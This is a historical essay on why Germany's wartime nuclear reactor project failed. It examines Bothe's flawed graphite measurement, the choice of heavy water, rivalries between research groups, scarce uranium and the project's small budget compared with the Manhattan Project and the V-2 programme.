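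Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's result directly. If he had known it and used the scattering value of 4.5 barns that he adopted in a 1944 article, he could have calculated an absorption cross section of about 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon, close to the 4.9 the Americans were using.

Air between the graphite blocks, which was Heisenberg's explanation, would have absorbed far too few neutrons to account for the excess absorption. Nitrogen absorbs neutrons, at about 1.9 barns per atom, but a cubic centimetre of air holds some 2,000 times fewer nitrogen atoms than the same volume of graphite holds carbon atoms. If air made up 1 percent of the sphere's volume, it would add only about 0.01 millibarns. To account for the excess of 4.5 millibarns, the sphere would have needed about five times its own volume of air. Park and colleagues also reject the air gaps, but they write that 1 percent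 of air would raise the absorption from 7.7 to 17.7 millibarns. That can be roughly right only if the 1 percent refers to mass or to the number of atoms, which would mean many times more air than the sphere could hold. The corrected figure strengthens their conclusion.

### The same puzzle at Columbia

Fermi and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who worked with him at Columbia, had much the same trouble. Szilard began asking American companies for their purest graphite in July 1939. He told Fermi that they should perhaps favour heavy water until they had reliable data on carbon.

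In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured about four tons of commercial graphite and got an absorption of 3.0 millibarns for carbon. This matched Heisenberg's estimate exactly and is close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think Fermi reached it through an error. The graphite must have contained boron, so its real absorption was well above 3. Fermi assumed that a cadmium shield stops only slow neutrons, but it also stops some faster ones, so he underestimated the absorption. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. Fermi's error had made graphite look more promising than it was, the opposite of the effect of Bothe's error.

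In early January 1941, about two weeks before Bothe reported, Fermi tested the ash of graphite from a small Pennsylvania firm, the Speer Carbon Company. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the larger National Carbon Company, had measured its boron by spectroscopy. His figure led Fermi to expect the ash to contribute 1.22 millibarns, but Fermi measured 0.53. Szilard suggested that the missing boron had escaped as vapour when the graphite burned. MacPherson replied that any such loss should be small, for theoretical reasons, and Bothe was making a similar argument in Heidelberg.

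Fermi and Szilard faced the same puzzle at Columbia, but they already had a measurement of the boron in the unburned graphite, so they could tell that burning had removed some of it. Bothe had an analysis that found no boron, so he attributed the neutron absorption to the carbon itself.

Szilard pressed National Carbon for graphite without boron, but the company replied that this would take more research than it thought worthwhile. In February 1941 he still considered beryllium and heavy water more promising than graphite.

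### How the Americans got usable graphite

The Americans found a better raw material. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, the solid carbon left after heating coal or oil residues, and petroleum coke is usually the purest. In the winter of 1941–42 the physicists Norman Hilberry and Samuel Allison visited the graphite maker Speer, which had discovered that coke from the nearby Kendall oil company contained unusually little boron.

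Hilberry and Allison asked Speer to leave out two other ingredients that brought in impurities, although this halved the yield. In May 1942 Fermi tested the new graphite in a pile and found a reproduction factor of 0.995, so a larger pile with slightly purer graphite would evidently work.

Speer Carbon could not make enough graphite, and the physicists wanted 250 tons by the end of the year. Hilberry told National Carbon's president that he could get the order Priority X, the highest rating in the American war economy. An official told him the next day that no graphite order had ever been rated above C. Within a week the War Production Board had taken over National Carbon's capacity.

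National Carbon raised its furnaces from 2,400 to about 3,000 degrees and doubled the heating time. It machined the blocks dry and had workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. The last shipment arrived on 2 December 1942, and Fermi's pile went critical the same day.

The table gives the absorption of the German and American graphites as physicists calculated it during the war and as Park and colleagues corrected it using the modern scattering value.

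| Graphite | Ash (percent) | Wartime figure (mb) | Corrected figure (mb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 0.092 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| National Carbon, ordinary grade | 0.075 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| U.S. Graphite | 0.053 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Speer, Kendall coke | 0.045 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| National Carbon, purified, Kendall coke | 0.030 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | none | – | 3.2 |

Switching from ordinary coke to Kendall coke cut the graphite's neutron absorption by 1.0 millibarn, and hotter furnaces cut it by another 0.4. Heat removed other minerals but very little boron, so the choice of coke mattered more. Even the ordinary American graphite, which Fermi's group found inadequate, was much better than the Siemens graphite.

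### Did American secrecy matter?

Fermi and Anderson's April 1940 result went into an internal Columbia report. By mid-1940, as Popp and de Klerk describe, American physicists had agreed among themselves to ask journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission.

Secrecy may have made the Germans give up on graphite more easily. A published value of 3.0 millibarns would have agreed with Heisenberg's estimate and made Bothe's 7.5 look suspicious. German readers might also have concluded from Fermi's use of commercial graphite that industrial material was good enough, and asked Siemens for more.

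The wrong measurement probably did not cost Germany a reactor. Hanle raised the possibility of boron contamination within three months of Bothe's test, without any American help, and his reports went to the army. It would have helped the Germans more to discover that a particular coke made much better graphite. The Americans learned that only in the winter of 1941–42, and the coke came from Pennsylvania.

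### Could Germany have made better graphite?

Park and colleagues argue that it could not. Siemens used imported American petroleum coke until the supply stopped in January 1940, then turned increasingly to coke made from coal as its supplies became worse and more varied. Coke was also in very short supply because the steel and aluminium industries needed it. The evidence about Siemens is thin, however. The firm's scientific and head offices ended up under Soviet occupation, and most of what Park and colleagues know comes from Allied inspections of a furnace plant in Bavaria.

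Erich Höhne, a former director of Siemens Plania, held the opposite view. In September 1947 he wrote to Heisenberg that he was surprised to read about the graphite problem, since nobody had ever raised it with him or his staff. He had "no doubt at all" that the firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time. Heisenberg replied that Höhne was probably right, if only the authorities had been interested enough to look into it.

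The letter is weaker evidence than it seems. Höhne wrote it after the war about his own firm's abilities, and he promised a purer product without mentioning boron. Park and colleagues suspect that he meant to use hotter furnaces. Siemens did later run its furnaces at 3,000 degrees, but that temperature would have left most of the boron in the graphite. Chlorine gas can remove boron, but that method dates from 1947.

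Still, Höhne's complaint points to a gap in the army's case. In February 1942 the army acknowledged that Bothe's sample had contained boron, and rejected carbon because making it purer was "practically impossible". If Höhne was right that nobody had asked the manufacturer, the army was relying on the failed Göttingen experiment and on Bothe's remark that his sample was probably the purest carbon available.

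Another objection is that the Siemens graphite might have been good enough. The reactor physicist Koester (1980), in *Zum unvollendeten ersten deutschen Kernreaktor 1942/1944*, praised Bothe's experiment as perfect and concluded that a reactor using the same graphite would have been possible. Park and colleagues draw the opposite practical lesson from the same study, because such a reactor would have had to be far larger than Fermi's.

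Both readings can be right, because a mixture that multiplies neutrons only slightly needs a very large pile. The critical radius is roughly proportional to 1/√(*k* − 1), where *k* is the neutron multiplication factor for an infinitely large pile. If German graphite had reduced *k* − 1 from, say, 0.04 to 0.01, the radius would have doubled and the pile would have needed eight times as much material. Fermi's pile contained about 350 tonnes of graphite, so the German pile would have needed about 2,800 tonnes.

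Popp and de Klerk sided with Koester in 2023, relying on the Siemens letters. They called the choice of heavy water "dubious" and estimated that it delayed the demonstration of a chain reaction by two years. They also made the good point that Harteck's dry-ice experiment offered a cheap way to test carbon, since frozen carbon dioxide avoids the problem of boron in graphite. A larger dry-ice pile might have shown that carbon itself was a good moderator, but it wouldn't have supplied the graphite for a working reactor.

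By 2026 Popp and de Klerk had changed their minds. In a joint paper with Reed, they describe both Bothe's measurement as "absolutely correct" and the decision to use heavy water as correct, which also reverses Reed's 2020 verdict. "Absolutely correct" goes too far, since Bothe's value for pure carbon was badly wrong. But the army had to choose between heavy water and the graphite it could get, and Bothe was right about that graphite.

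His mistake could still have done some harm by discouraging a search for purer graphite, which was pointless if carbon itself absorbed 7.5 millibarns but well justified if it absorbed 3 to 5. Hanle removed this obstacle in April 1941, but as late as March 1942 he wrote that better boron measurements would be worthwhile only if anyone was still considering carbon.

### When did the army choose heavy water?

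The sources disagree about when the army made the decision, and Bothe's measurement can't have caused it if the decision came first. Popp and colleagues date the decision to May 1940, but they also write that the army based it on Bothe's measurement, which he reported eight months later. Park and colleagues treat the army's review of February 1942 as the formal decision. In their 2023 paper, Popp and de Klerk write that the army decided shortly after Harteck's experiment of early summer 1940, and that no document records the decision.

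If the army decided in May 1940, Bothe's test would only have confirmed its choice. The army must already have had other reasons. Heisenberg doubted carbon, Höcker had calculated that heavy water would work far better, and Joos had reported that ordinary graphite contained too much boron. Germany had also just invaded Norway, which had the world's only large heavy-water plant.

A final decision that early seems unlikely, however, because Bothe was still proposing a carbon pile in June 1940, and he and Hanle kept testing graphite into 1941. More likely, the army leaned towards heavy water from mid-1940, Bothe's result largely ended interest in graphite, and the 1942 review made the choice official.

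This would also fit Walker's account that the army fully considered Hanle's correction and chose heavy water mainly because of cost. Making large amounts of graphite without boron or cadmium looked too expensive. Heavy water seemed easier to secure, and several German scientists had long experience with it. In August 1940 Döpel had shown in Leipzig that it would make an excellent moderator. Popp and colleagues add that Germany did not pay for deliveries from occupied countries, and that the navy, which was interested in reactors for submarines, would have preferred a compact design.

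### What the choice cost

Heavy water makes up only about one part in 6,500 of ordinary water. The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro collected it at Rjukan as a by-product of making hydrogen for fertiliser. Electrolysis splits ordinary water slightly more readily than heavy water, so heavy water builds up in what remains.

According to Walker, the plant made only 20 litres a year before the expansion, and the Germans ordered the company to raise this to a tonne. Popp and colleagues give an initial output of 10 kilograms a month, about five times as much, so the two figures may describe different stages of the expansion. Harteck developed a better process, which eventually raised output to 180 kilograms a month.

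At 10 kilograms a month, the plant would have taken more than forty years to produce the five tons that Heisenberg and Döpel wanted for a self-sustaining pile. At 180 kilograms a month, it would have taken about two years and four months without interruptions.

But the plant was an obvious target. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water. American bombers attacked the site in November, and the Germans then gave up production there. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water towards Germany.

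In 2023, Popp and de Klerk estimated a two-year delay. That is a plausible estimate of how long the Germans had to wait for heavy water, but rejecting graphite caused the delay only if a graphite pile would have been ready sooner, which is doubtful with the Siemens material.

The army also had another way to get heavy water. By February 1942 its researchers had developed production processes that could be added to German power stations and fuel plants, and they expected these to yield many times the Norwegian output. Popp and colleagues agree that Germany could have built several of these heavy-water plants, although air raids would have threatened them.

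The Manhattan Project built four heavy-water plants, one in Canada and three in the United States, even though its main reactors used graphite. The plants started up in 1943 and produced about 30 tonnes of heavy water by the end of 1945. Germany, whose whole reactor programme depended on heavy water, never built a full-scale plant at home.

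## How fragmented was the project, and what did that cost?

Once the army had settled on heavy water, the project depended on small batches from Norway. Rival groups divided both the heavy water and the uranium among themselves. Some physicists have argued that pooling the materials would have given Germany a working reactor. Later calculations suggest that the combined stock would have fallen just short.

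### Who worked where

Fewer than a hundred scientists took part, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities. By the time the army withdrew in 1942, nine groups did most of the work, and their directors largely set their own agendas.

| Director | Place | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg | Leipzig, then Berlin | piles, isotope separation, nuclear constants |
| Diebner | Gottow, later Stadtilm | piles, nuclear constants |
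| Hahn | Berlin | new elements, fission products, isotope separation, nuclear constants |
| Bothe | Heidelberg | nuclear constants |
| Harteck | Hamburg | heavy water, isotope separation |
| Clusius | Munich | heavy water, isotope separation |
| Kopfermann | Göttingen | isotope separation |
| Stetter | Vienna | new elements, nuclear constants |
| Riehl | Auer company, near Berlin | uranium production |

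Five of the nine groups worked on separating isotopes, and five measured nuclear constants such as cross sections. No group had more than about seven scientists. Willibald Jentschke, a physicist in the Vienna group, recalled that the group could choose its projects freely as long as it measured nuclear data.

According to Popp and de Klerk, the army never called together the groups in one field to compare progress and concentrate on the most promising methods. The groups did have some contact, although Popp and de Klerk write that they had none. Kant describes a three-day conference on the whole project in Berlin in February 1942, and Bothe advised on the pile experiments in Leipzig and Berlin. The scientists could hear about each other's work, but nobody seems to have used that knowledge to close one line of research and strengthen another.

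In autumn 1939 the army planned to centre its uranium research on the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, with university groups taking on special questions. But the institute's physicists would not accept Diebner, whom they considered a mediocre scientist, as their director. He also supported the regime, and Karl Wirtz reacted by saying, "We have Nazis in the institute." As a compromise, Heisenberg was brought in as an adviser. He soon set the scientific direction, although he still worked mainly in Leipzig. Kant concludes that the institute became a centre only in form; in practice it was one group among several.

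Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor with a private laboratory in Berlin, led another group outside the Uranium Club. He had funding from the Reich Postal Ministry, and at times his group had some ambition to build a bomb. One of its members, the physicist Fritz Houtermans, predicted in 1941 that an element beyond 93 would be better suited to fission. The Uranium Club had known about element 94 since the previous summer. Most of the club's scientists kept their distance from Ardenne, and many were hostile to him. At Farm Hall, the detained scientists said they knew of no other serious uranium research in Germany, which Kant takes as a sign of how little they knew about Ardenne's team. But Ardenne's results were small, so this division probably did the project little harm.

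### Secrecy and distrust

Early in 1940 the army ordered the groups to keep their results secret even from each other. Each group sent its reports to the army in ten typed copies, and the army occasionally compiled some into booklets for the other groups. This arrangement may be why Bothe never heard directly of Hanle's boron measurement.

Knowledge of plutonium seems to have spread unevenly too. Popp and de Klerk note that after the news of Hiroshima reached Farm Hall, only Heisenberg, Weizsäcker and Diebner spoke of "94" (plutonium), while Hahn and many others kept saying "93". *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a transcript in which Gerlach, who had run the whole project since January 1944, asks whether the Americans could have separated "93". Some of this may have been loose wording, since element 93 turns into 94 within days. But Wellerstein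 also counts poor coordination and a lack of shared knowledge among the programme's many problems. Diebner said almost nothing at the news, so Wellerstein finds it hard to gauge what he knew of American work, though he would think it strange if Diebner had known about the bomb project and Heisenberg had not.

Politics added to the distrust. Diebner, his superior Erich Schumann and the young physicist Erich Bagge belonged to the Nazi party or supported it, while Hahn, Harteck, Heisenberg, Gerlach and Wirtz did neither. Heisenberg had already undergone a year-long SS investigation, with several interrogations in Berlin, and took care not to raise new doubts about his loyalty. Wirtz later recalled a lack of confidence between the groups. Popp and de Klerk argue that scientists far from Berlin were reluctant to speak up when they did not know the official line, and that this made it easy for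 Heisenberg and Diebner to steer the project.

Many of the quarrels had little to do with politics, though. Kant mentions animosity between Heisenberg and Harteck, neither of whom supported the party, and between Heisenberg and Bothe, whom some had preferred as director of the Berlin institute in 1942. Some experimenters had not wanted theorists in the project. Horst Korsching, one of the younger men at Farm Hall, summed up relations between the groups: "Each one said that the other was unimportant." Gerlach contradicted him vehemently, but Kant thinks Korsching was right.

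### Did the reorganisation of 1942 help?

The German historian Klaus Hentschel calls the Uranium Club "only a loosely knit, decentralized network of researchers" with very different agendas. He contrasts the Americans' teamwork with the Germans' cut-throat competition, personal rivalries and fights over limited resources.

The Alsos mission, the American team that investigated the project at the end of the war, reached a similar but more qualified conclusion. Its investigators thought the United States had, in some respects, also farmed out research to many small groups, but that the Germans lacked overall direction, unity of purpose and coordination. They described bickering over materials and an unwillingness to share information among the army's group, the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics and the Postal Ministry. They also thought that the first two had benefited, on the whole, when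 the Reich Research Council brought them together in 1942.

Some evidence supports this last judgement. Popp and de Klerk agree that Heisenberg and Diebner cooperated better after the summer of 1942. Höcker, a theorist from Heisenberg's circle, worked out how to calculate Diebner's cube arrangement by treating the cubes as spheres, and Heisenberg's group eventually adopted the cubes at Haigerloch.

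But the reorganisation did not merge the two pile groups. Esau, who took charge late in 1942, had little political power despite his grand title. As his deputy, Diebner handled much of the coordination of a project in which his own group competed for uranium and heavy water. Reed reports that in February 1943 the president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society told Esau that he would personally divide the research between Berlin and Gottow. The army withdrew its remaining support the following month, on condition that Diebner's group could carry on with money from the Reich Research Council. The groups went on building separate piles, though the Alsos investigators may have been right that they exchanged ideas more easily after 1942.

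### Harteck's dry-ice pile

In the spring of 1940 Paul Harteck wanted to build a pile from alternating layers of uranium and heavy water. There was not enough heavy water, so he thought of using dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) instead. Carbon and oxygen both absorb very few neutrons, and the chemical company I.G. Farben already made dry ice in bulk as a refrigerant. Harteck got about 15 tonnes of it free. The block was not refrigerated, so he had to work before it evaporated.

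Harteck asked Diebner and Heisenberg to lend him all the uranium oxide they had, and they sent 185 kilograms. He put it into shafts drilled in the block of dry ice and found no multiplication of neutrons. He could still measure how far neutrons travelled in dry ice and how strongly the uranium absorbed them.

Popp and de Klerk cite a recent calculation that 12 to 20 tonnes of oxide, or 65 to 108 times what Harteck received, would have made such a pile critical, depending on the arrangement. They conclude that Germany could have demonstrated a chain reaction early, quickly and at almost no cost.

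The estimate is hard to reconcile with the 37 tonnes of oxide, 5.6 tonnes of metal and 350 tonnes of graphite that Fermi needed two years later. Fermi's pile had a volume of about 195 cubic metres, based on the dimensions Reed gives. Fifteen tonnes of dry ice fill only about 10 cubic metres, and dry ice slows neutrons less effectively than the same volume of graphite. Popp and de Klerk argue that the cold would have helped, because slower neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. But neutrons at the temperature of dry ice are only about a fifth slower than at room temperature, and other nuclei also capture slower neutrons more readily. A critical pile would almost certainly have needed far more dry ice as well as more uranium.

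Wirtz made the more modest claim after the war that, with enough oxide, Harteck would most probably have demonstrated neutron multiplication and so changed the course of the whole project. That is more plausible, because even a small pile can show a net gain if the mixture is good enough. The oxide's purity is a problem, though. Wirtz suggested adding unpurified material to the stocks, and Popp and de Klerk say that impurities matter less in uranium than in a moderator. But Reed reports that Fermi's group blamed impure oxide for a loss of a few percent in its first test pile of 1942, and that its first pile with a *k* above 1 used very pure oxide and exceeded 1 by only 0.4 percent. Dry ice absorbs fewer neutrons than graphite, which would have given Harteck more room, but impure oxide might still have hidden the gain.

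Accounts differ on why Harteck got so little oxide. Kant, following a biography of Harteck, writes that he received all that was available at the time. This may be true of that spring, since German refining had barely started and the Belgian stocks were out of reach until the invasion in May. But Wirtz remembered "relatively large stocks" and found it hard to understand why the project had not released them.

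A shortage of uranium oxide cannot explain why nobody repeated the experiment. By the end of 1940, Heisenberg and Wirtz had 6.8 tonnes of it in their paraffin pile in Berlin. At about the same time, Bothe and a colleague in Heidelberg mixed about four tonnes with water in an earthenware vat. Unless both groups used the same oxide, they had nearly eleven tonnes in total. The Berlin group used its oxide with paraffin, a moderator that could never have produced a critical pile. Harteck, who did not believe that carbon was unsuitable, moved on to enrichment at Diebner's urging.

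Wirtz considered it "a possibility" that Diebner had wanted to keep such experiments for his own group. Popp and de Klerk reject this because Diebner was a junior official in a strict hierarchy, and blocking a breakthrough out of selfishness could have brought dismissal or a charge of sabotage. They assume his superiors were paying attention, but they also report that the head of the Army Ordnance Office from 1940 had no special interest in the project and that Schumann called it "atomic nonsense". Diebner may therefore have had a good deal of freedom.

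Heisenberg gave another reason after the war, saying that he had opposed Harteck's "big experiment" with "twenty tons of dirty uranium oxide" and had disliked the idea of doing the whole project at once. Popp and de Klerk infer that he knew what Harteck needed and feared that a success would lead to a bomb programme. His words are also consistent with a theorist's preference for small steps and a poor relationship with Harteck. He was recalling these events long afterwards. The three reasons are compatible. Oxide was probably short in May, and by the time there was more of it, neither Heisenberg nor Diebner much wanted to give it to Hamburg.

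### The divided cubes and heavy water

The rivalry between Heisenberg and Diebner had a longer effect. Diebner had been a government consultant before the war, and Park and colleagues write that he lacked the academic standing to bring the institutes under his authority. Heisenberg thought little of him as a scientist. Relations worsened in 1942, when Heisenberg took over the Berlin institute and Diebner went back to the army's test site at Gottow. From then on, each ran his own series of piles and needed his own uranium metal and heavy water.

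Wirtz claimed that one larger experiment using all the uranium and heavy water could have produced a critical pile. The history of a five-pound uranium cube lent support to his claim in 2019. The cube had reached Timothy Koeth at the University of Maryland in 2013, with a note saying that it came from "the reactor that Hitler tried to build". Tests showed that it was natural uranium and had never been in a critical reactor, which was consistent with an origin at Haigerloch.

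In *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (2019), Koeth and Hiebert describe a box of recently declassified papers, labelled "German Uranium", that Koeth found in the American National Archives. The papers covered roughly 400 cubes from Diebner's experiments, of the same size and shape as the 664 at Haigerloch. Koeth and Hiebert concluded that the combined stock of about 1,064 cubes would have been more than enough to make the Haigerloch pile critical.

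Koeth and Hiebert based their argument on the claim that the design might have worked with 996 cubes, 50 percent more than it had, and cited the 2009 Italian simulation. Park and colleagues later rejected it and put the minimum at 1,500 cubes and 3,390 litres of heavy water. Koeth and Hiebert co-wrote that later study, which undercuts their earlier conclusion.

The combined stock would have included about 71 percent of the cubes required and too little heavy water. The amount of heavy water is less certain. Park and colleagues write that Heisenberg's team took about half of the project's supply to Haigerloch. Since Haigerloch had 1,400 litres, this implies a total of roughly 2,800 litres. Adding the 590 kilograms in Diebner's third pile to the Haigerloch supply gives only about 1,900 litres. Even the higher figure is nearly 600 litres too low.

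A rough calculation shows how near a pooled pile would have come. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, lost neutrons reduced *k* from 1.116 for an infinitely large pile to 0.938 at Haigerloch. One can write this as

*k* = 1.116 / (1 + loss)

which makes the loss term 0.19 for the pile as built. The term shrinks as the pile grows, roughly in proportion to 1/volume^(2/3). If the volume had grown 1.6 times, in line with the number of cubes, the loss would have fallen to 0.14 and *k* would have risen to about 0.98. For a pile with 3,390 litres of heavy water, 2.4 times the Haigerloch amount, the same formula gives 1.01. That agrees well enough with Park and colleagues' minimum.

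Pooling would therefore have closed about two-thirds of the gap. This supports Koeth and Hiebert's more cautious claim that pooling would have brought the Germans significantly closer to a working reactor.

Uranium was the easier shortage to fix. Reed (2019), in *A note on German uranium stores*, calculates that the 1,064 cubes weighed about 2.5 tons, compared with 5.6 tons of metal and 37 tons of oxide in Fermi's first critical pile. That shows the difference in scale between the programmes, but Fermi's pile used graphite, and Chicago Pile-3, which used heavy water, went critical with about as much uranium as the pooled cubes contained. Reed adds that much of Germany's uranium was in plates. The 436 missing cubes would have weighed about one ton, and Heisenberg's last plate pile alone held 1.25 tons. If those plates were still available, the Germans had enough metal.

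Even together, the German groups did not have enough heavy water. Chicago Pile-3 held some 6,300 kilograms, about twice the higher estimate for the whole German stock in the last winter of the war. Pooling would have helped even less earlier. Popp and de Klerk suggest the army could have prepared a vessel for all the heavy water that had arrived by mid-1942, but the Leipzig pile of that spring had only 140 kilograms, and Heisenberg and Döpel thought they needed five tons.

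### Was dispersal the problem?

The Manhattan Project was also spread across many sites. It pursued several competing enrichment processes, built reactors with both graphite and heavy water, and restricted what each group could tell the others. Dispersal alone therefore cannot explain Germany's slow progress. The Americans had people who could decide between groups and move scientists and materials accordingly. Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, took charge of all reactor work in December 1941, and Reed notes that within weeks Fermi's group in New York was preparing to move to Chicago.

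Having two pile groups also helped the Germans somewhat. Diebner's cubes worked better than Heisenberg's plates, but Heisenberg kept using plates until the end of 1944. He was the obvious choice to lead a single project, which might have put all its materials into the worse design. Competition between designs was useful only if someone compared the results and gave the next delivery of materials to the better one. Yet after Diebner's two successful cube piles in 1943, most of the heavy water went to plates in Berlin.

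Unifying the project would not have sped up work on a bomb, because no German group was studying plutonium itself or designing a weapon. A critical pile at Haigerloch would have given the physicists a chain reaction at very low power, with no proper means of controlling it.

Some people in Germany did have the power to move materials. In 1939 the army had seized Esau's uranium and called up the Göttingen physicists who formed the core of the first Uranium Club. As Popp and de Klerk point out, the army could have used the same powers to claim all the heavy water for one experiment. Esau was too weak to do this after 1942. Gerlach had accepted the leadership only on condition that he had absolute authority over the distribution of funds, but he let the two groups continue separately.

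In the last winter of the war, the Berlin group's supplies arrived at Stadtilm in central Germany, where Diebner now had his laboratory. For a short time, nearly all of the project's uranium and heavy water was in one place. Heisenberg then pressed Gerlach to let him rebuild his pile at Haigerloch, and Gerlach agreed. Heisenberg's team left with most of the uranium and about half of the heavy water.

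## Could Germany have afforded a crash programme?

The uranium and heavy water that Heisenberg and Diebner divided between them were scarce partly because the project was tiny. Popp and de Klerk put its total cost from 1939 to 1945 at about 10 million Reichsmarks, and DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* gives a budget of 8 million. The Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars.

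Germany could have paid for a much larger project, and it had uranium that nobody in the project used. But it lacked refined metal, heavy water, safe places to build and, above all, time. Even a crash programme that began in 1940 would probably have come too late.

### How small the project was

The gap between the two budgets depends on the exchange rate used. In 2023 Popp and de Klerk used five marks to the dollar, which makes the American budget a thousand times larger. Their 2026 paper with Reed uses 2.5 marks, which halves the ratio to five hundred. The American economy was about 2.3 times the size of the German one in 1940, so at the 2.5-mark rate the United States spent a little over 200 times as much relative to the size of its economy.

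The 10 million marks may leave out most salaries, because the army paid only for materials and equipment while universities and institutes went on paying their staff. But there were few salaries to add, since by Walker's count the project had about 70 scientists at its peak in 1942, of whom about 40 gave it more than half their time. Popp and de Klerk conclude from post-war scientific reviews that three-quarters of the work was basic science, such as measuring nuclear data. At most ten of the Army Ordnance Office's roughly 5,000 officers and civil servants worked in Diebner's nuclear section.

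The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, but most of them were building or running factories. The staff of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, are a better comparison for 70 German scientists. Some 2,500 physicists, chemists, engineers, machinists and others worked there at the peak, and Germany had no such laboratory.

The project also had very little engineering. Popp and de Klerk found no graduate engineer in it and only one industrial participant, the Auer company, which refined the uranium. But the Degussa company made the metal, and Anschütz built the centrifuge. Still, no German firm had a job like that of DuPont, the American chemical company that was the main contractor for the plutonium works at Hanford.

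### The scientists Germany lost

A quarter of Germany's physics professors had to leave their posts in 1933, according to Popp and de Klerk, and more people left later. Lise Meitner, who had worked with Hahn for decades, fled in 1938. Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, had to leave when he refused to become a German citizen. Some of the exiles, including Frisch and Peierls, then worked for the Allies.

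Popp and de Klerk warn against making too much of these losses. They point out that the exiles at Los Alamos, who knew their former colleagues well, believed they were in a close race. This is weak evidence, because the exiles did not know what was going on in Germany. Popp and de Klerk also argue that the uranium project never required more than the remaining scientists could do. That argument is sound for the small project that existed, but a crash programme would have needed far more specialists, and the expulsions would have hurt it more.

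The army also took people from its own project. Members of the Uranium Club were officially indispensable and exempt from military service, but in 1941 the armed forces drafted ten of the younger staff of the physics institute in Berlin, including almost all the doctoral students who worked directly on uranium. Germany evidently chose to use these people elsewhere, so their loss is a sign of the project's low priority rather than of a shortage of people.

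### The Belgian uranium

Most of the world's uranium came from the Belgian Congo, where it was mined by Union Minière du Haut Katanga. According to the National Park Service, the company's head, Edgar Sengier, shipped about 1,200 tons of ore to the United States in 1940, partly to keep it from the Germans. When German troops invaded Belgium in May 1940, Union Minière had concentrates there containing 844 tonnes of uranium oxide, of which 370 tonnes went to Germany during the war.

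The 370 tonnes of unused Belgian oxide contained about 314 tonnes of uranium. Reed gives the fuel load of one Hanford reactor as 255 tons, so the oxide held enough uranium for a full-sized plutonium reactor.

The project drew on Czech mines instead, chiefly at Joachimsthal, which yielded around 10 tonnes of uranium a year. Nobody tried to raise this output. *Uranium from German Nuclear Power Projects of the 1940s* (2015) dated surviving pieces of the project's metal to between 1940 and 1943 by measuring the thorium-230 that had built up since the uranium was purified. The metal's rare-earth content and strontium isotopes pointed to ore from what is now the Czech Republic. The tests found none from Belgian ore, but they covered only a few pieces and cannot rule out that some Belgian uranium reached a pile.

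At least some of Germany's uranium went into shells. Speer, the armaments minister, later wrote that in the summer of 1943 he released about 1,200 tonnes of it for solid-core ammunition. That is far more than the 370 tonnes from Belgium, so he may have been counting ore or unrefined concentrate.

Refining was the bottleneck, and Auer purified only 30 tonnes of oxide during the whole war. The figures for metal look contradictory. Popp and de Klerk wrote in 2023 that Degussa made 5 tonnes for the research programme, while the 2026 paper puts total German production at 13.7 tonnes.

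Both can be right if most of the metal never reached the experiments. Popp (2021), in *Why Hitler Did Not Have Atomic Bombs*, lists 755 kilograms of uranium in the fourth Leipzig pile, 864 in the largest of the early Berlin metal piles, 540 in Diebner's third pile and 2,200 in the last Berlin plate pile. These add up to about 4.4 tonnes, and the groups would have needed less if they reused any of the metal. Other accounts give less for two of the four piles, which would lower the total. The experiments therefore fit a supply of 5 tonnes much better than one of 13.7. It is unclear what happened to the other eight or nine tonnes.

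### The V-2 as a test

Many people have thought that the great strain on Germany's wartime economy was enough by itself to rule out a crash programme. Popp's *Langsame oder schnelle Neutronen?* quotes the view that a bomb was unthinkable even with the regime's full support, because the 2 billion dollars and 300,000 workers needed would never have been available.

The V-2, a ballistic missile with a conventional warhead, is the best test of this claim because the same state paid for it during the same war. The programme cost about 2 billion marks. Popp and colleagues calculate that this was about as large a burden on the German economy as the Manhattan Project was on the American one. The table converts their figures at 2.5 marks to the dollar. The American figures for individual sites are totals up to about the end of 1945.

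| Programme or site | Cost | In million marks | Share of V-2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium project | 10 million marks | 10 | 0.5 percent |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 million dollars | 185 | 9 percent |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 million dollars | 975 | 49 percent |
| V-2 | 2 billion marks | 2,000 | 100 percent |
| Oak Ridge (enrichment) | 1.2 billion dollars | 3,000 | 150 percent |
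| Whole Manhattan Project | 2 billion dollars | 5,000 | 250 percent |

Germany could not easily have copied the Manhattan Project, but it spent more on rockets than the Americans spent on Hanford and Los Alamos together. The rockets also displaced other weapons. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books judged that each V-2 took at least as much skilled labour and material to build as a modern fighter aircraft. The main factory made 600 to 700 V-2s a month from September 1944.

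Prisoners built that factory and much of its output. After British bombers attacked the rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, the regime moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany. The SS brought in concentration camp prisoners, who dug, blasted and slept underground amid dust, hunger and disease. Rocket assembly began in late December 1943. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*, registered deaths rose from 5 in September 1943 to 669 in January 1944. By early April nearly 6,000 prisoners had died or had left on transports for the dying.

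The SS sent about 60,000 people to this camp system, called Mittelbau, and between 20,000 and 25,000 of them died. Neufeld (2020), in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the V-2. V-2 attacks killed a little over 5,000 people on the Allied side, about half as many as died making the rocket. Neufeld thinks that up to 10,000 more prisoners may have died making V-2s and their parts elsewhere, but nobody has tried to count them.

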